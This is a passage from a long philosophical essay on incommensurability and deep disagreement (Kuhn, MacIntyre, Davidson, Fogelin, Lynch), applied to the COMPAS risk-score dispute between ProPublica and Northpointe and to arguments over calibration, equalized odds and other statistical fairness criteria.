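This affects only clusters of words that people learn together, such as "force", "mass" and "weight". The two astronomers can still agree about where in the sky Mars will appear tonight. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) wrote only that one theory's vocabulary cannot define *all* of the other's terms, so most of them may still be definable. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis had always been local in this way, so the later version was not a retreat. Kuhn did retract one claim, that historians who make sense of abandoned theories are translating them. He came to think that they learn the old language instead and become bilingual.

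Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the qualities that scientists look for in a theory, and argued that these guide a choice without dictating it. Two scientists may both value accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently, and so back different theories without either being irrational. They would still share the same standards. Kuhn also held that the standards themselves vary with the paradigm, and only this second idea could leave the two sides without a common standard.

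### Valid arguments from rival premises

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took the word "incommensurable" from the philosophy of science and applied it to everyday moral argument. In *After Virtue* (1981), he described three debates he thought typical of modern societies: one about war, one about abortion, and one about private schools and medicine. In the third, one side argues that justice demands an equal opportunity for all citizens to develop their talents, which they can have only with equal access to health care and education. It concludes that the state should pay for both out of taxes and abolish private schools and private medical practice. The other side starts from the premise that people have a right to take on only the obligations they choose, so doctors and patients, teachers and parents must be free to make whatever contracts they like. It concludes that the state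 should allow private practice and stop licensing doctors.

Both arguments are valid, or could easily be made so. If the two sides trace their arguments back to their premises, they arrive at equality and liberty, and MacIntyre thought that our society has no established way of weighing one against the other. So they can only assert and counter-assert, which he suspected was why moral debate sounds so shrill. He added that someone who has no reason that could convince an opponent presumably had none when making up their own mind.

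Later in the book, MacIntyre describes the same conflict between two citizens who disagree about taxes. The first has worked and saved to buy a house and educate his children, and thinks nobody has a right to take what he has legitimately earned. The second is struck by how arbitrary inequalities of wealth are, and thinks justice requires taxing people to meet the needs of the poor. MacIntyre could find no neutral scale for weighing the first citizen's claim, based on entitlement, against the second's, based on need.

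MacIntyre called this "conceptual incommensurability", because each premise uses a different moral concept. The label is misleading, since each citizen understands the other's concept. On his account, they lack a shared way of weighing claims based on need against claims based on what someone has earned.

MacIntyre also noticed that people in these debates talk as if they had a common standard. Someone who says "Do it because it is your duty" claims to give a reason that holds whoever says it, whereas "Do it because I wish it" gives a reason only to those who already care what the speaker wants. MacIntyre explained this mismatch historically, arguing that moral words once belonged to ways of life in which people agreed about what a human life is for, and that we have kept the words but lost the agreement. He compared us to people who recite fragments of physics after a mob has burned down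 the laboratories.

Chappell, one of MacIntyre's critics, asked when things had ever been different, pointing to the assemblies of classical Athens and revolutionary France. MacIntyre (2008), in *What More Needs to Be Said?*, replied that he had never denied those conflicts. In his view, modern disputes are distinctive because people appeal to an impersonal standard while plainly having no hope of changing their opponents' minds by argument. He also conceded that *After Virtue* had not explained this adequately, because he had tried to do without the metaphysical idea that human beings have an end given by their nature.

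One can accept MacIntyre's observation without his history. But he makes the deadlock look more complete than it is by giving each side a premise without exceptions. Very few people believe that they have only the obligations they chose; most accept some duty to their elderly parents, for example. The two taxpayers also have more in common than "entitlement" and "need" suggest. MacIntyre himself points out that the first thinks he *deserves* what he worked for, and that the second thinks the poor do not deserve their poverty. If both appeal to desert, they have at least one standard to argue about.

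### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre did not conclude that such disputes are hopeless. In the prologue to the 2007 edition of *After Virtue*, he describes how one tradition of enquiry can defeat another even when the two share no neutral standard. His examples of rival traditions are the Aristotelian one he belonged to, a school of Buddhism and modern utilitarianism. The process has three stages:

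1. People in one tradition learn to think as if they were convinced members of the other.
2. From that position, they identify problems that matter greatly to the rival tradition and that its members have failed to solve by their own standards.
3. They show that only their own tradition can explain why the rival got stuck, and that it has the means of getting unstuck.

Victorian doctors who blamed cholera on foul air illustrate this on a small scale. By their own standards, they had to explain why the disease killed far more people in London houses supplied by one water company than in neighbouring houses with the same air but a different supplier. The theory that cholera spreads in water explained both this pattern and why the foul-air theory had seemed so convincing, since sewage often got into the water in places that stank.

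That case is easy because both camps counted deaths in the same way. In ethics, people can often deny that an apparent problem is one. Critics say that utilitarianism would allow a judge to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. Some utilitarians treat this as a difficulty their theory has to solve, and others accept the implication. MacIntyre admits that members of a defeated tradition may be unable to see that they have lost, and that such an enquiry may end without a result. Still, his account lets a critic do more than repeat a premise, because the second stage uses the opponent's standards instead of neutral ones.

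### Could there be a language that nobody can translate?

MacIntyre's first stage depends on people being able to learn a rival's way of thinking. This would be impossible if neither side could make any sense of the other's framework. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot even make sense of such a case.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, starts from the proposal that people have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that do not translate into each other. We then need some way to tell that a stranger's noises are a language at all, and believers in alien schemes say that a language either organises the world or fits it. Davidson replies that organising a closet means arranging the things in it. We can't tell that strangers arrange things differently unless we can pick out the same things they do, which already requires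 a good deal of translation. He adds that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

Davidson thinks that this description is empty, and uses the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth to explain why. Tarski required a theory of truth for any language to yield, for every sentence of that language, a statement like this one:

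"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence into the language we are using. If nobody could translate a language, we would have nothing to put there, and Davidson holds that we would not understand what it would be for that language's sentences to be true.

That leaves partial failures of translation. If you are watching a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl," he may have mistaken one kind of boat for another. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can work this out only because you assume that he agrees with you about nearly everything else, such as that there is a boat and it has masts. Interpreters always have to assume that speakers are right about most things, or they could never begin. We can therefore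 make sense of a breakdown in translation only when most translation succeeds, and no principle can then force us to say that the difference lies in people's concepts rather than their beliefs. Davidson also remarks that Kuhn brilliantly described how things looked before a scientific revolution in modern English.

MacIntyre answered in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that understanding a language does not require translating it. People can learn a second language much as they learned their first, by living among its speakers, without matching each word to one they already know. Only someone fluent in both languages can see that a sentence in one has no equivalent in the other. MacIntyre's upbringing may have influenced this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he learned Scots Gaelic from an aunt, and his early life combined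 a Gaelic culture of stories with a modern culture of theories. One of his examples was a city that Irish speakers called Doire Columcille, after St Columba's oak grove, and English settlers called Londonderry. The names refer to the same place, but each also implies something about whose place it is.

Davidson could reply that a bilingual who explains all this to us in English has translated it, even if at length. Kuhn would deny that, because explaining an old concept does not let us make the old claims in our own vocabulary. But this dispute is much smaller than it first appears, because all three believe that a patient outsider can come to understand the other side. If so, nobody can coherently claim both that their opponents' view is wholly unintelligible and that they know it is mistaken.

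Davidson's argument doesn't rule out incommensurable standards. It shows at most that people who disagree must share many beliefs, and they might share thousands about boats and snow without sharing the few they need to settle an argument about taxes.

### Arguments that lack a background

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, the American philosopher Robert Fogelin (2005) asks what happens when people lack the beliefs that a particular argument depends on. He begins with a man who explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. Someone replies that he should go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. The two can argue because they agree about many things that neither mentions, such as where the shops are and that stinking fish is bad. They also share ways of settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more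 triples last year, for example, can look it up. A fan who asks why anyone should trust the record book gets no answer, because nobody takes the doubt seriously.

Fogelin took this picture from *On Certainty*, the notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote near the end of his life. Wittgenstein observed that we can doubt some things only because we do not doubt others. He compared the propositions we do not doubt to the hinges on which a door turns, and later philosophers call them hinge commitments. In one passage, he imagines people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could call them wrong, but we would be judging them by our own practice. We could also give them reasons, but only up to a point, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". His example is missionaries converting natives.

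Fogelin argued that a deep disagreement arises from a clash between framework propositions of this kind. The two sides may be unbiased, consistent and precise, and may have answered every ordinary criticism, yet they go on disagreeing. Further facts do not settle the matter. For example, people on both sides of the abortion debate can agree about when a foetus has a heartbeat and still differ over its moral status. Fogelin concluded that such disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, because the conditions for arguing do not exist.

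Fogelin's most detailed case is the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair because they benefit some people who never suffered from discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Defenders reply that white people as a group wronged black people as a group, so one group owes the other a remedy. The two sides can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether only individuals have moral claims or groups have them too. (Fairness metrics divide in a similar way, since equalized odds compares groups and individual fairness ignores them.) But in a footnote, Fogelin remarks that everyone he has met sees some force in the appeal to individual rights, while many see little in the appeal to group rights. If so, the opponents' argument carries weight with the defenders, which a deep disagreement is supposed to rule out.

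Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, disagreed with Fogelin and thought that people often reach shared beliefs by arguing, rather than needing them before they start. People do argue about abortion and quotas, some of them very well. They expose hidden weaknesses in each other's positions, discover some in their own, and negotiate terms they can live with for a while. Lugg also noted that Wittgenstein wrote about claims that it makes no sense to deny, such as that one has two hands, whereas reasonable people can doubt whether groups have rights.

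That last point is hard to answer, but Lugg's optimism is easier to doubt. He thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that the dispute over quotas and other racial preferences would become resolvable in time. Yet in 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions over the dissent of its three liberal justices. In *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, Davson-Galle (1992) agreed with Fogelin that a disagreement could defy rational resolution, but argued that a single proposition might be enough to cause one. Wright usefully separates Fogelin's modest claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from his radical claim that they are beyond rational resolution altogether. For example, a manager who despises a job may change her mind after doing it for a month, with good reason but without anyone having argued her out of her opinion.

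### What is missing?

Fogelin left it unclear what kind of background the two sides lack, and there are at least three accounts of it.

The first follows his remark that a claim like "the foetus is a person" is backed by a system of beliefs, models and habits that support one another. On this account, deep disagreements are clashes of worldview. This fits the way such disputes spread, since people who start by arguing about abortion are soon arguing about souls, scripture and the point of sex. But the account is vague, because everyone's worldview differs a little from everyone else's, and most of us still agree about many things.

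Michael Lynch located the clash in epistemic principles, which tell people what methods to trust. In his example, Abel believes that the earth is 7,000 years old because his holy book overrides other evidence about the distant past, while Cain trusts only inferences from fossils and historical records. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes Lynch's four conditions, which amount to these:

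1. The two sides share a goal, such as finding out the truth.
2. Their principles recommend different methods, and those methods can lead to incompatible beliefs.
3. No further principle that both accept would settle the matter.
4. Each side can justify its principle only by an argument that relies on the principle.

The third account appeals to hinge commitments. Philosophers' examples include the commitments that the earth is more than three minutes old and that memory is reliable. Duncan Pritchard holds that all hinges express one overarching commitment, that we are not radically mistaken in our beliefs. Since everybody shares that commitment, he thinks people can sometimes get around a clash over lesser hinges by finding other common ground. But if hinges are this basic, hardly anyone in a public controversy disputes them, and both taxpayers, for example, trust their memories.

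Lavorerio (2021), in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements*, tested accounts of this kind against the 2014 debate between the science communicator Bill Nye and the creationist Ken Ham. If Lynch were right, she reasoned, the two should have argued mainly about whether to trust the Bible, and Ham should have dismissed any evidence against it. Instead, Nye spent most of his time on the evidence for evolution, and Ham reinterpreted that evidence to fit Genesis. Lavorerio thinks Ham would happily endorse inference from the fossil record, since he believes the fossils support his view. She concludes that the two were defending utterly different ways of making sense of the same thing.

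But people on a stage do not always say what their beliefs rest on. Near the end of that debate, someone asked both men what would change their minds. Nye said evidence would, and Ham said nobody would ever convince him that the word of God was not true. Ham's answer, which came out only when he was asked directly, was much closer to Lynch's Abel than the rest of the debate was.

Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement". Fogelin invented it, so philosophers can't test a definition of it against ordinary usage, as they can with knowledge. They also disagree about the typical cases. Fogelin chose abortion and quotas, where the two sides probably share some more basic moral principles, while many later writers prefer disputes with creationists and conspiracy theorists. *What are Deep Disagreements?* (Arroyo 2024) tries to put the literature in order but ends up with two ideal models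 instead of one.

Melchior would rather study rationally irresolvable disagreement, and he distinguishes two kinds. A disagreement is objectively irresolvable if no rule of rationality would resolve it, even if both sides followed the rule. It is subjectively irresolvable if the two sides' beliefs about evidence and rationality overlap too little for them to agree, even if each side follows its own beliefs faithfully. The distinction explains why philosophers have talked past each other. Some have argued that both sides could always resolve the matter by suspending judgment. That may be sound advice in the objective sense, but it doesn't help with a creationist who sees no reason to take it. Subjective irresolvability is very close to what incommensurable standards would produce, so little is lost by giving up the word "deep".

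### How to recognise it

People may call a dispute incommensurable simply because they are tired of it. Turner and Campolo, who edited a collection of replies to Fogelin, credit the contributor Adams with asking how we know that a seemingly intractable controversy really is a deep disagreement. Persistence and anger are equally weak signs of deep disagreement. Agreement on the facts is not enough either, since it is just as common in verbal disputes and in disputes between people who weigh the same values differently.

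Conceptual incommensurability should affect what people are able to say. To a Ptolemaic astronomer, the claim that planets orbit the sun is more garbled than false. The untranslatable words should also come in clusters, so that explaining one requires others that are equally hard to translate. A single untranslatable word is only a gap in the vocabulary, which a definition can fill. The best evidence comes from people who have lived in both frameworks. They should be able to say which proposed equivalents are wrong and predict how a newcomer will misread the words. If Davidson is right, anyone who claims that two frameworks are incommensurable should also be able to point to the much larger part that translates easily.

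The question put to Ham and Nye is a good first test for incommensurable standards. People who share a standard can usually agree on what would settle a dispute before they know the result, as the baseball fans do when they check the record book. If the two sides name different things, each can be asked to defend its choice. A side that can defend its standard only by relying on that standard meets Lynch's fourth condition. Even then, there may be a criticism that the side must answer by its own standards, as in MacIntyre's second stage, and it takes a serious search to show that there is none.

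The two citizens who disagree about taxes understand each other, but their standards may still be incommensurable. To test this, the second could ask the first about a neighbour who worked just as hard and then lost everything to an illness. If the first answers that bad luck gives nobody a claim on his savings, and can defend this only by repeating that they are his, MacIntyre's diagnosis would fit. If he hesitates, the second has found a reason that counts for both of them.

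## Did the two sides of the COMPAS dispute mean the same thing by "fair"?

The two sides originally argued mostly about whether the software was "biased". ProPublica wrote in its headline that it was biased against black people, and Northpointe replied that the data did not support this. ProPublica summarised the reply as saying that the program was "equally fair" to black and white defendants, and most scholars have since discussed the case in terms of fairness. The two sides used "biased" and "fair" roughly as opposites, so a test of what they meant by one word has to cover the other.

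### What both sides took for granted

Northpointe and ProPublica could argue over the same table of figures because they agreed on several things that neither stopped to defend:

1. Recorded reoffending is the outcome that matters. Both sides counted new arrests. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote of the 51% of black defendants who "actually did commit crimes" and, a few lines later, of the 39% of white defendants who "actually went on to be arrested", as if these were the same thing.
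2. Racial groups are the right comparison. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who defended the scores in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, dropped everyone who was neither black nor white before they began.
3. Predictions may guide decisions about detention. ProPublica objected to how the errors fell, but its reply does not ask courts to stop predicting.
4. Fairness shows in statistics. Each side rested its case on rates for whole groups.

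The third item is the weakest. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote that they did not endorse risk assessment at sentencing. They also noted that Northpointe had developed these scales for people under supervision after a conviction, whereas Broward County used them on people awaiting trial. They considered whether courts should use such tools a question of social policy, not statistics. They accepted the use of these tools for the sake of argument, which is enough to start a debate about bias.

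By Strawson's test, then, the question of whether COMPAS was biased arose for both sides. Their shared presuppositions made it possible for them to be asking the same question, but that doesn't show they were, since two people can agree about every river and building in a town and still mean different things by "bank".

### Treating like cases alike

According to the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the two sides shared a more specific idea, that fairness means treating like cases alike, which is the constant part of justice in Hart's account. She adds that this principle cannot settle the dispute because it supports either metric. Northpointe compared people with the same score and found that they reoffended about equally often, while ProPublica compared people who later did the same thing and found that they had received different scores.

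Hellman's entry describes ProPublica's version slightly differently, as requiring that people who are equally *likely* to reoffend get the same score. Equalized odds does not require this. Suppose a tool calculates everyone's exact chance of reoffending, which is either 80% or 20%, and flags everyone at 80%. In one group of 100 people, 50 have the higher chance, and in another group of 100, only 20 do. The tool treats equally risky people identically, whatever their group. But it will typically flag 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (20%), and 4 of the 68 in the second (6%). Anyone who thinks this is unfair must hold that two people are alike when they go on to act alike, even if their chances of reoffending were different. The two sides therefore shared the principle and disagreed about what makes two defendants alike.

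One could object that this principle is too accommodating to count as a shared idea. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, warns that automated systems can satisfy it too easily, because their whole purpose is often to find differences between people that seem relevant to a decision. A lender's software can nearly always find some correlation to explain why two applicants were not alike.

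Still, the principle does rule out some complaints. Hellman borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg between complaints that compare one person's treatment with another's and complaints that do not. A defendant wrongly flagged as high risk makes the second kind if he says that he deserved a low score, whatever anyone else got. Northpointe could have closed the gap that ProPublica found by raising the false positive rate for white defendants to 45%, but that would not have helped him. ProPublica's reply quotes the law professor Danielle Citron making both kinds of complaint, about a result that is 40% inaccurate and also "skewed against a subordinated group". ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed only about the comparative complaint, so they were at least making the same sort of claim.

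### The argument without the word

Applying Chalmers's test here means barring "biased" as well as "fair". Much of the argument then disappears, because both sides accept the counts in the Broward table. ProPublica even accepted the company's explanation of them, that a group with more arrests will have more people in the higher risk categories, calling it "true, but not the whole story".

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from a statistical mistake that either side could have found with simple arithmetic. In its technical response, ProPublica argued that a white defendant with a high score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one, and cited likelihood ratios as proof. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a high score multiplies the odds that someone will reoffend. In the Broward data it is about 2.2 for white defendants and 1.6 for black defendants, so a high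 score raised the odds more for white defendants. But their odds started lower, and white defendants with high scores still reoffended slightly less often than black defendants with high scores (59% against 63%).

Settling the arithmetic leaves a harder disagreement about whether judges should rely less on the tool because, among people who would not reoffend, it flags black defendants about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe thought they should not, arguing that false positive rates were of "no practical use" to an official assessing an offender, because nobody knows at that point who will reoffend. ProPublica thought they should, since judges use the scores to decide who gets drug treatment, who goes home before trial and who goes to prison for longest. This disagreement can be stated without the words "fair" or "biased", and it was part of the argument from the start, so by Chalmers's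 test the dispute was not merely verbal.

Whether a court should use COMPAS at all is a separate question, and it divides people differently. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp denied that the tool was biased without wanting it used at sentencing. Someone else could think it biased and still prefer it to judges because they believe judges are worse. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* gave, as one reason for answering ProPublica, the fear that policymakers would wrongly think risk tools worse than the existing system. So the two sides could have agreed about whether to use COMPAS and still disagreed about how much the gap in false flags should count.

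### What the impossibility result implies about meaning

The proofs that the metrics conflict are about prediction, but one can infer something about meaning from them, because proving that no tool can satisfy two conditions requires stating both in the same vocabulary. Chouldechova's equation includes both the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. The legal scholar Melissa Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the same point with a two-by-two table that has predictions along the side and outcomes along the top. ProPublica calculated its rates down the columns, and Northpointe calculated its rates across the rows.

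A supporter of predictive parity can calculate a false positive rate and still support predictive parity. Kuhn's astronomers could not do the same with their rival concepts of a planet. The impossibility result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the two metrics belong to untranslatable languages.

The impossibility theorem is not evidence that the two sides meant the same thing by "fair". A showroom may have no car that is both the cheapest and the fastest, but we can't infer from this whether two customers arguing about the "best" car share a standard. The two sides' findings about COMPAS were also consistent with each other. "COMPAS is fair" and "COMPAS is unfair" contradict each other only if "fair" means the same thing in both sentences, and no theorem about error rates can establish that.

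The result also leaves open whether the reasons behind the metrics can be judged by a common standard. People can translate a rival's metric exactly and still see no reason to care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes a related warning from Green and Hu that treating an incompatibility between statistics as an impossibility of fairness in general is "mistaking the map for the territory".

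### One word in four disciplines

Hellman complains that scholars writing after the dispute leave fairness undefined and so "often talk past one another". But in her view, "algorithmic fairness" just means ordinary fairness applied to algorithms, so these scholars may be discussing the same concept and failing to explain themselves.

*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) traces some of the confusion to differences between disciplines. American lawyers connect fairness with discrimination, which can mean treating people differently because of their race or adopting a neutral rule that harms one race more without good reason. They also connect it with due process, meaning a person's chance to see and challenge the evidence. Philosophers may treat fairness as a virtue, a duty, a matter of consequences or a principle for distributing a society's goods. Social scientists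 look at institutions and power, and many doubt that one can isolate race and hold it constant. Computer scientists and mathematicians usually define fairness for a particular task, such as dividing a cake so that nobody prefers someone else's slice.

The word "algorithm" causes similar trouble. In a standard computer science textbook, it means a well-defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses it for the whole process by which people get something done with a computer, including their own decisions. When two people call an algorithm fair, one may be talking about a formula and the other about the whole process by which a court uses that formula to make decisions.

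To sort this out, Mulligan and colleagues wrote a list of questions they call a fairness analytic, and applied it to the use of risk scores before trial. These are the parts that bear most directly on the dispute:

| Question | Answers in the COMPAS case |
|---|---|
| What is fairness for? | Probably common ground: respecting each person's dignity and giving people what they deserve |
| What should it deliver? | For Northpointe and the courts, the same rating for the same measured risk; for ProPublica, similar error rates across groups as well |
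| How should one judge it? | Northpointe and the courts look at whether the procedure is the same for everyone; ProPublica and civil rights groups look at the consequences |
| Whose interests count? | Those of the accused alone, or those of victims too |
| How widely does it apply? | To the tool's performance overall, or, for a defendant, to the case in hand |
| What is the system? | The scores, the scores as judges use them, or the whole process that puts people in jail |

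ProPublica and Northpointe take opposite sides in the second and third rows. They agree in the last row because both evaluated the scores largely in isolation from what judges did with them, which is a fifth assumption they shared. A researcher who studies how judges respond to scores would be answering a different question from either of them.

The agreement in the first row is less secure. Mulligan and colleagues write that the participants "might well agree" about the purpose of fairness, which is a reasonable guess about what people would say if asked. They also cite interviews by the sociologist Angèle Christin in which a senior judge described the same case, with the same defendant and lawyers, ending in completely different decisions two weeks apart. "Is that justice? I think it is," the judge said. Perhaps he thought no two cases are ever really the same. But on its face, he was rejecting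 even the demand to treat like cases alike, and both Northpointe and ProPublica would have found that alarming.

Mulligan and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how the tool performed. This is right except for quarrels like the one over likelihood ratios. But they describe the disagreement in two ways that do not fit together well. They say that people conflated different concepts under one name, a problem that better definitions ought to resolve. They also call fairness essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, and nobody expects definitions to settle a dispute of that kind. Their own analysis favours the second description, since they start from a shared purpose and find the parties disagreeing about how to serve it.

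### Three readings of the exchange

If the dispute was verbal, it should have ended once each side understood what the other was measuring. That took about two months. In July 2016, ProPublica answered one of Northpointe's objections by explaining that the company was describing predictive values, while ProPublica had reported true and false positive rates. The dispute continued anyway. This is only weak evidence that they disagreed about more than words, because Northpointe was defending its product and ProPublica its story, so both had other reasons to keep arguing.

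Parts of the exchange were disagreements over words. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp used "bias" to mean predictive bias, as professional testing standards do, and accused ProPublica, which had meant something broader, of failing to test for it. Even people who know the difference between the metrics can confuse them. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, but the 45% was the false positive rate, not the share of higher-risk labels that were wrong.

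Hamilton's study gives the best support for reading the exchange as a metalinguistic negotiation, a fight over what "biased" should mean. Northpointe called its own statistics "correct" and its interpretation "proper". It labelled ProPublica's error rates "Model Errors" and its own preferred ones "Target Population Errors", capitalized like established terms. Hamilton searched the company's public documents and found neither label from before the dispute. Hamilton used critical discourse analysis, a method for finding attempts to control an audience through language, so the study was likely to find some, and it concentrates on Northpointe because of the company's financial interest. But the invented labels are hard to explain except as an attempt to settle which errors would count as important.

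Northpointe argued that ProPublica was wrong, rather than treating "fair" as a word it could define as it liked. More importantly, each side at some point accepted the other's kind of evidence. ProPublica's argument from likelihood ratios was mistaken, but it depends on the idea that a score is faulty if it means different things for different races, which was Northpointe's concern. Northpointe defended COMPAS with a statistic called the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and which was 0.69 for both races. Hamilton considers this a contradiction, because the statistic is calculated from the error rates that the company had dismissed. That seems too harsh, since the statistic summarises those rates over every possible threshold, and one can consistently value the summary and distrust a comparison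 at a single threshold.

Hamilton's other example is much more damaging to the company. In its 2017 guide for practitioners, Northpointe reported that COMPAS had similar false positive and true positive rates across groups in a California county, and presented this as evidence of "model error fairness". If the company had meant only predictive parity by "fair", equal error rates would have been no evidence of fairness.

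The record therefore fits rival conceptions of one concept better than it fits either alternative, although the two sides also argued over labels and sometimes misread each other's terms. They agreed that a fair score treats like defendants alike and that both kinds of statistic are relevant to whether it does, but they disagreed about which should prevail when the two conflict. Northpointe was writing for people who work in criminal justice and evidently expected them to count equal error rates in the program's favour, though it may have praised whichever metric made its product look good.

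## Can one side give reasons that the other has to answer?

The philosophers who took up the COMPAS dispute had less at stake than Northpointe or ProPublica, so they were freer to concede a point to an opponent. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, noted that ProPublica gave no clear argument that unequal error rates are discriminatory. Philosophers have since tried to supply arguments for and against each metric.

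If calibration and equalized odds belonged to frameworks that were closed to each other, supporters of each metric could ignore every reason for the other. But when an argument for one metric starts from something that supporters of the other already believe, they have to give up that belief, accept the conclusion or explain why it doesn't follow.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for a case so simple that everyone would agree about it. Each person in a population gets a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or B, and the task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predict heads if it is above 0.5.

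Hedden considers this method perfectly fair, and no other method can be expected to predict as well. It ignores which room people are in, and the label is plainly the right thing to look at. He then fills the rooms as follows, supposing that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| Room | People | Label | Prediction | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
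| A | 8 | 0.125 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility results don't apply. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, so equalized odds is violated. Predictive parity is violated too, because a prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups is satisfied. The others are violated because the coins in room A are easier to predict than those in room B.

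Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. A supporter of equalized odds can't dismiss this as the opinion of someone who happens to care about calibration, because the argument relies only on the judgment that reading the labels is not unfair to anyone in room B.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept Hedden's argument but deny that it applies to most machine learning. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't measure a defendant's risk this way, so a program has to infer it from what other people did. The criteria might still be necessary for such predictions to be fair. Hedden had already partly answered this objection. He replaced the coins with any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, allowed for any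 degree of background injustice, and assigned people to the rooms at random. The criteria can fail in the same way, even though nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. But this version assumes that each score equals that individual's true probability, which we usually can't get from other people's data.

Another reply is that Hedden's example leaves out history. He admits that his rooms are not the basis of any oppression and have no effect on anyone's coin, whereas race affects how people behave and what data a program has about them. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that standards of fairness for predictive models can depend on such facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve that accuracy without making predictions for the advantaged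 group unreasonably worse. They don't expect this standard to hold "in every logically possible world", so they can accept Hedden's verdict on the coins and still object to a real model.

These positions are closer than they look. Hedden denies that fairness always requires equal accuracy, and Lazar and Stone claim that unequal accuracy can be unfair here. Hedden also thinks we sometimes have good reason to modify or abandon a fair predictor because of its effects on a disadvantaged group. Even if both sides stopped using the word "unfair", they would still disagree about who should act. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. He would keep the charge and cut poor people's income tax. Lazar and Stone think engineers are responsible for making their models just, but want them to be wary of trying to engineer a just society.

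### The student who got a B

Long (2020) argued against equal false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning* with an example about grading. Every essay in a course deserves either an A or a B. One discussion section has 20 A essays and 10 B essays, and the other has 10 A essays and 20 B essays. The grader gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 A essays in the first section wrongly get a B, a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 4 of the 10 in the second, a rate of 40%.

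Filbert, a true A student in the second section, got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in the first section, since the grading procedure was the same in both. He turns this into a general argument:

1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer that they had belonged to another group.
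2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can base a complaint of procedural unfairness on it.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Long starts with the same complaint as ProPublica, that of a person who got a bad result by mistake. Anyone who accepts the complaint but rejects Long's conclusion has to say which step of the argument fails.

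However, Long's argument may prove more than he wants. Suppose the grader doesn't know which section an essay comes from, and misreads one A essay in ten as a B and one B essay in five as an A. The false positive rate is now 10% in both sections. If the first section has 20 A essays and 10 B essays, she gives 10 Bs, of which 8 are correct. If the second has 10 A essays and 20 B essays, she gives 17 Bs, of which 16 are correct. A B is therefore right 80% of the time in the first section and 94% in the second, so predictive parity fails. Filbert still has no reason to prefer either section, because his essay has the same chance of being misread in both. By Long's test, then, this difference in reliability isn't unfair either. He could reply that the grader should take the section into account once she knows about the difference, but he would need a reason other than Filbert's preferences.

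Long's other main argument is that equalizing false positive rates would sometimes be absurd. Suppose officials used COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk got money. Defenders of equal error rates can accept this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the legal scholar Sandra Mayson and the philosopher David Gray Grant for the intuition that extra false positives are unfair to black inmates if they lead to incarceration, but not if they lead to a helpful service.

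Accepting it means that the statistic matters because of what the errors do to people. Long agrees that these effects matter. He would set a different threshold for a group that suffers more from wrongful detention, and he sees many reasons to believe that black defendants do. He also accepts that a high false positive rate can do extra damage to a community when many of its harmless members are in jail. Long's preprint calls equal false positive rates "an incoherent standard". The abstract of the version he published in 2021 drops that charge but hardly concedes the point, since it calls them "morally irrelevant".

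### Belief and action

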